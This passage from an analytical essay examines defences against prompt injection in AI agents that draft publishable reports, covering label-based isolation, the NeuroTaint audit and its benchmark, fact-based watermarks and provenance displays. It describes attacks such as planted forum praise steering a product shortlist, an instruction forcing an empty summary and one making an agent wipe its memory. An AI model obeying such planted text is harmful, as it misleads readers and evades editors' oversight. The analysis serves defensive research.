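These systems are good at stopping planted text from triggering an action the user never authorised. But the user did authorise publishing a report, and the report is supposed to contain outside material. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as inconsequential by default, and Zverev and colleagues list reporting to the user among the permitted uses of the isolated model's output. This makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user can ignore a bad answer, but when the reply is a draft for publication, its text can itself do harm.

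One AgentDojo attack closely resembles the planted forum praise. It tells an AI travel agent to say that the user should absolutely visit a place because it is so gorgeous. Costa and colleagues don't count this as a real injection, because it changes the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking secrets. They state that FIDES does not protect against it.

How Costa and colleagues count such cases affects the results. With the rules switched on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 11 successful attacks in the travel tasks against a basic planner and 14 against one that kept all untrusted text in variables. Costa and colleagues reclassified all 25. Their main reasons for reclassifying attacks across the benchmark were that the scoring was wrong, that the rules allowed the action, or that the attack had only altered text. The scoring recorded no successful attacks against FIDES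 in the travel tasks, but its design does not guarantee that result.

The FLOWSH results show a similar gap. Six of the ordinary runs used untrusted but public material. The agent completed all six without requesting approval, because nothing secret could leak and the rules let it write untrusted text to its working folder. Writing a product guide from public web pages is the same sort of job. FLOWSH would label the file U, but no one would have to look at the label before the guide went to the editor.

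Omissions can get through in the same way. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the isolated model to write an empty summary. The agent sends the empty summary without breaking any rule about its actions, because the decision to send it came from the user. An instruction planted in a forum thread could likewise make the isolated model report nothing about a rival product.

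Changing the limit on publishing doesn't solve the problem, because a limit of T would block nearly every report based on the open web and a limit of U would block none.

### Approval and quotation

Defenders of these systems can reply that the finished draft still carries the label. Costa and colleagues point out that an application could show the label to the user or block the marked text. Kolluri and colleagues also want approval screens to show the labels and the data's origin, but they leave designing those screens to future work.

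The best argument for labels that trigger approval is that they can make requests rare enough for people to take seriously. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up. With FLOWSH, the first request concerned the attack itself in 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the model received the planted text, so a person would have seen it before having to answer any other requests in that run.

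That advantage mostly disappears with reports. The attacks on FLOWSH tried to do things like overwrite a protected file, which few ordinary tasks require, whereas most reports use some untrusted page. An editor would get a request for almost every draft and would soon approve them without reading them. Zverev and colleagues also assumed an approver who always decides correctly. So did Kim and colleagues, who say nobody has verified that the extra information improves people's decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The antivirus shortlist names a product but not who recommended it on the forum.

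Confining untrusted material to quoted, attributed fields looks more promising to me. The isolated model would read one page at a time, so each extract would depend on a single page:

label(extract i) = label(page i)

The ten pages would then produce nine extracts labelled T and one labelled U, instead of an entirely untrusted draft. Ordinary software would add each source's name and date, so no model could remove them by paraphrasing. Readers would see "a forum user wrote last month that..." instead of the laundered "users recommend". FIDES can already build answers like this, because its planner can write a sentence containing a variable's name and let the software fill in the text afterwards.

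Copying the forum user's exact words would be safer than summarising them, because a summary can contain the model's mistakes as well as the forum user's. CaMeLoT ranks the isolated model's output as less trusted than the page it came from, which suits publishing for the same reason.

The over-marking returns as soon as a model combines the extracts. To rank the products, it would have to read all ten, and the ranking would get the label U. But a publisher could borrow the FIDES idea of separate limits for separate parts of a call:

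| Part of the published report | Limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist and conclusions | T | The model that writes them reads only trusted extracts |
| Quotations | U | Software adds the source and date |

Under this rule, a forum user could comment on products but couldn't add one to the shortlist or get a rival removed, because the model that chooses the products would never read the thread. The magazine would miss good products that only forum users have noticed, but it would lose less than if it ignored user-written pages altogether. When the Cornell researchers tried ignoring those pages, the reports got worse. None of these studies tested such a rule on published reports.

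Someone also has to decide which pages to label T. If a respected review site has copied the praise from the forum, the praise is labeled trusted and can go straight into the shortlist. Zverev and colleagues similarly warn that if a user mistakenly lists a bad site as trusted, its owner can then mark planted text as trusted too.

Even a correct label describes only where a claim came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's output from what supports it, and notes that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Similarly, if nine trusted pages repeat one anonymous guess, the guess is still labeled T.

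## Tracing a finished draft back to its sources

Labels work only if the agent's software attaches them while the agent is running. A magazine that uses an ordinary agent has no labels, but it may have a log of what the agent read, saved and wrote. If it does, it can audit the log to work out which sources shaped a finished draft.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, an audit of this kind. It needs a record of the user's request, the agent's reasoning, every tool call with its result, and every use of the agent's memory. It runs offline, so it can't block the agent's actions, but a publisher could run it before an editor approves the draft.

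### How NeuroTaint works

For the antivirus report, the audit would go like this:

1. NeuroTaint turns the log into a graph. Each tool call is a node, including the one that opened the forum thread and the one that wrote the report, and the connections show where content could have gone next. If the agent saved a note about the thread, NeuroTaint stores the thread's label with the note and restores it when a later session opens the note.
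2. It compares the report with every source that the graph connects to it, looking for shared wording or similar meaning.
3. If it finds no match, it asks another language model whether the agent would still have written this report with neutral text in place of the source. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint records that the source influenced the report.

The comparison in step 2 starts with the cheapest checks. Where it can, NeuroTaint adds a random code to a page as the agent receives it, then looks for that code in the report. It also measures how much wording the two texts share. For reworded text, it converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

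similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and NeuroTaint normally reports a match at 0.60 or above. Finally, it cuts the page into short pieces and compares each one with the report, because two sentences of praise hardly change the overall meaning of a long thread.

In the scenario with the reworded patient note, comparing meanings still connected the memo to the web page. FIDES, the label-based system, also flagged the memo, but only because the agent had opened a web page before writing it. It would therefore flag any memo researched online.

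Only step 3 has much chance of detecting that the thread made the agent leave out a rival product. Its evidence is weak, though, because NeuroTaint has another model predict what the agent would have done, and estimate its own confidence, instead of rerunning the agent. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If two threads contain the same praise, replacing either one may change nothing, so the test could find that neither influenced the agent.

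### The benchmark

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built. It has 20 scenarios in each of 20 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sink in 200 of the 400 scenarios, but not in the other 200.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a flow that it flagged | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
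| Clean scenarios that it flagged | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right (187 of 203 for NeuroTaint), and recall is the share of real flows that the tool flags (187 of 200). F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FIDES flagged clean scenarios almost as often as real flows, so its flags were of very little use here. But its developers designed it to block actions during a run, not to explain a finished draft. It also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which may reflect how the researchers connected it to them more than FIDES itself. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that counts unsafe actions, the two systems had nearly equal F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993.

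TaintBench probably makes NeuroTaint look better than it is. Cai and colleagues fixed the scenarios' labels before comparing the systems, but they wrote the scenarios around the same three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. They also say "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If that means the clean scenarios needed a closer match to trigger a flag, the reported number of false alarms is too low, because a real auditor doesn't know in advance which drafts are clean.

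The agents in the main test ran on GPT-4.1-mini. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's recall dropped to 0.547. Some of the flows counted as missed probably never happened, because a stronger model can refuse a planted instruction and the benchmark still counts the scenario as a flow.

### One draft in a thousand

Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a flow, but planted text is presumably much rarer in real drafts. NeuroTaint's false alarm rate was 16 / 200, or 8 percent. Suppose that a publisher audits 10,000 drafts and that one in a thousand contains planted text. NeuroTaint would flag 10 × 0.935 = 9.35 of the planted drafts and 9,990 × 0.08 = 799.2 of the clean ones, so

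P(planted | flagged) = 9.35 / (9.35 + 799.2) ≈ 0.012

An editor would have to investigate about 86 flagged drafts to find one with planted text. The absence of a flag would be more informative, reducing the risk that a draft contains planted text from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 14,000.

NeuroTaint's 8 percent false alarm rate is too optimistic for research reports. In 14 of TaintBench's 200 clean scenarios, the output covers the same topic as an untrusted source without drawing on it. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14, but only 2 of the other 186. The overall rate is low mainly because the benchmark has so few cases of the first type. Every page an agent opens for a report on antivirus software is about that topic, so the false alarm rate there could be far higher.

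NeuroTaint detects content that moved from a source into a draft, which is also routine in legitimate research, so even a correct flag doesn't show that anything is wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 65 percent of reports without planted text use something from an untrusted page. If NeuroTaint flags 93.5 percent of those and 8 percent of the rest, it flags about 6,350 of the 9,990 drafts without planted text. Only about one flagged draft in 680 would contain planted text.

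The same difficulty affects tools that measure how strongly outside text influenced an agent's action. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number, so the payment legitimately depends on outside data. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases for *Influence Is Not Authority*, moving one such detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result while keeping the action identical. The influence score looked more like an attack in all 24. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than switching to an action the user hadn't authorised.

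Cai and colleagues tried having a second model review NeuroTaint's flags and decide which flows were unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 179 of the 187 correct flags and dismissed all 16 false alarms. That left no false alarms in 200 clean scenarios, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. At that rate, if one draft in a thousand contained planted text, about 6 percent of the flags left after review would be correct.

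The reviewing model also had an easier job than an editor has. Its instructions were to treat the source as untrusted or sensitive, and to count the benchmark's marker codes as unsafe if they reached the output. An editor reading two sentences of forum praise has no such marker to look for.

### Working back from a known problem

Audits are much more useful when there is already a reason to suspect a draft, such as a reader's complaint about one of the products. With NeuroTaint's benchmark rates, the share of correct flags would be:

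| Share of audited drafts with planted text | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 56% |
| 1 in 2 | 92% |

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts from an action someone has already found suspicious, such as a deleted file, and works backwards to the text that caused it. The tool looks for tool calls that don't fit the user's request. In logs that mixed successful attacks with 1,800 ordinary requests, it found the planted text's entry point 94.17 percent of the time. An editor who asked for a report and got one would have no odd call to start from, and *AgentTracer* excludes attacks that trigger no tool call.

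*AttnTrace* (2025) describes a test closer to an editor's problem. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word paper containing a hidden request for praise. They then used a smaller, open model to score how much each 100-word segment of the paper had contributed to the review. The segment with the request scored highest, and the analysis took 36 seconds. The test covered only one paper, and the researchers already knew it contained a hidden request. Some segment always scores highest, even in a paper with no hidden request, so a person still has to read that segment and decide whether it belongs there.

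### A signature made of facts

The owner of a document can also mark it in advance, so that whatever a model writes about it reveals the source. The ICML organisers did this with stock phrases, which rewording can remove. *SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts instead.

For each scientific paper, they select 24 true facts that ordinary reviews seldom mention and arrange them in 12 pairs. A code of six zeros and six ones picks one fact from each pair, and hidden text in the paper asks any model reading it to mention the chosen facts in its review. To check a review, a second model looks for statements that imply either fact in each pair. It skips pairs where it finds neither fact, finds both or can't tell. If at least eight pairs are readable, then

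score = matches − mismatches

A review with 11 readable pairs, 10 of which match the code, scores 10 − 1 = 9. Reviews of marked papers averaged about 10.8 readable pairs, compared with fewer than 1.5 for reviews of unmarked copies.

| Share of marked reviews detected | ICML 2023 papers | ICLR 2024 papers |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 100% | 98% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 68% | 92% |
| Paraphrase by a model warned of an unknown mark | 98% | 94% |

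Oddly, the model that was told the text might carry a mark did less damage to it than the model that only paraphrased. But it wasn't told which facts carried the mark, so these results don't show what a well-informed opponent could do.

The test was also small and tightly controlled. The published rates are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 reviews per conference, from ten papers. One model wrote every review, in a fixed layout with a set place for each fact. A model that does not follow hidden instructions would leave no signature.

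An editor can't use SemTrace to trace the forum praise, because nobody marked the thread beforehand. A testing laboratory that had marked its own page could use SemTrace to check whether a magazine's agent had read that page.

The method is a form of planted text, since someone other than the reviewer decides which true facts the review mentions. The detection rates therefore also indicate how well flattering facts chosen by a planter might survive rewriting. An editor would have even less reason to remove these facts than to remove a bland phrase, because each one would be accurate and present in the source.

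### Records that travel with the text

Readers of the published report don't have the agent's log, but the publisher can give them some evidence of the report's history by attaching a digitally signed record. To sign a file, software computes a short fingerprint of it and combines the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

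A signed build record identifies the version of the source code used in a software release and the system that assembled it. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines, defines a common format for such records. A rule requiring one could have stopped the unauthorised Cline release, because the outsider published it directly and had no access to a record signed by Cline's build system. The rule would not have stopped the Amazon Q release, because the intruder's code was already in the project's repository when the automatic release ran. An accurate record would have correctly identified that repository as the source.

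Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attaches a similar signed statement to a media file. The statement can name the publisher, the tools used, the edits made and the files that went into the work. The standard was developed mainly for images and video, and copying a paragraph of text usually leaves the statement behind. The magazine could sign its antivirus report this way, and the signature would be valid even with the planted praise inside, because a signature only shows who approved the text.

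The signed statement could list every page the agent read, but the signature would prove only that the magazine issued the list. The log behind the list must also be reliable. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a planted instruction makes the agent clear its working memory. Their method assumes that attackers can't change the logs. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that they rarely reported logs that reveal tampering.

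Other records show which parts an AI system wrote. Coding agents can add a line naming themselves to each set of changes they save. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the limits of such labels. A single pull request may combine human code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. A count of labels misses any agent that didn't add one. Information stored only in the programmer's editor can disappear before the code is merged. If nearly every change has the label, reviewers may stop noticing it.

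*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies, makes the most demanding proposal. It calls for a record of which entries an AI system filled in, which a person typed and which a person confirmed against the source. It also says that every sentence combining the studies' findings should be traceable to a verified entry or a confirmed analysis.

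| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed build record | Which code and which system produced a release | Whether someone planted part of the code |
| Content credential | Who signed the file and what they said about its history | Whether that history is complete or true |
| Label on a code change | That an agent reported taking part | What the agent had read |
| *ARISMA* record | Which entries a person checked against a source | Whether the source is honest |

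The last record would be the most useful for the antivirus report, because it would lead the editor to the thread. Someone would then have to find out who wrote the praise.

### Sources beside each sentence

A reviewer is more likely to use a trace that appears next to the text. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes several existing designs, including Traceable Texts, which links phrases in an AI-written summary to the matching phrases in the source, and InkSync, which highlights information that a model has added and prompts the user to verify it.

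Creating these links by hand is slow. For *TROVE* (2025), eight graduate students spent about 510 hours tracing 5,199 sentences to their sources, or nearly 6 minutes per sentence, even though they began with a model's suggestions. At that pace, a 40-sentence antivirus report would take about four hours. Models can add the links, but *GenProve* (2026) reports that they leave some sentences unlinked and link others to passages that are on the right topic but don't support the claim.

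Reviewers also have to look at the sources. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI answers that listed sources, although they opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The sources' good reputations may explain much of the drop in reliance. In a small survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

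Showing the relevant passage on screen means reviewers don't have to click through to the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had another AI system's explanation of the answer.

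The published averages make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers each group caught. Let W be the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted. People judged correctly when they accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, so accuracy = (acceptance − W) + (0.30 − W), and therefore

W = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) / 2

With the AI explanation, people accepted 86.5 percent of answers and judged 80.8 percent correctly. W is then about 0.18, which means they accepted roughly 60 percent of the wrong answers. The same calculation for each group gives:

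| Shown beside the answer | Average time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 2% |

Showing people source passages saved time without any clear loss of accuracy, while showing them an AI system's opinion made them miss far more errors. The test conditions favored source displays, because the researchers excluded people who hadn't opened the material.

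Law, Li and colleagues (2026) studied claims about website visits in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* and also found a benefit. In two experiments with 90 people each, links to the steps behind a figure made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate, compared with no explanation.

All the wrong answers in the study by Irons and colleagues contradicted the article. Planted praise in a draft matches its source, so comparing the two wouldn't expose it. A source display could even make the praise more convincing. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a user study of eight people, one of whom said evidence felt more trustworthy when its keywords matched the question and answer.

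Single scores for how well sources support a text have a similar weakness. In *Beyond “Made with AI”*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 81 people true and invented summaries. People couldn't tell them apart unaided, but could do so easily when a display showed how much evidence supported each one. The researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always right. When they tested the real scoring method on 200 AI-generated answers, it ranked a false answer below a true one only 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The method gives Wikipedia the highest reputation score and Reddit the lowest, although strangers can edit both.

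No one seems to have published a test of whether source displays help reviewers catch planted text. In the study by Li and colleagues, unaided people noticed a manipulated agent only 8.6 percent of the time. A fair test would need planted claims that match their sources, as well as drafts without planted text to measure false alarms.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents the most promising design, in which reviewers open a citation in stages, first to an excerpt from the source and then to the evidence in the works that the excerpt cites. In a laboratory study, people using this design revised AI-written claims substantially better than people using an ordinary chat tool, with about the same effort. If a respected review site had copied its praise from the forum and linked to the thread, an editor could discover the copying without leaving the draft.

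Editors who can see a long source trail may still need a short conclusion about what it shows. Jiao and colleagues gave the model that most often presented weak claims as fact a map of which page cited which, and it still did so in 22 of 30 scenarios. When they told it that the claim rested on one weak source, it did so in none. Editors may respond differently from a language model, but a note such as "one anonymous post, no independent source" would probably help them more than a diagram of ten linked pages.
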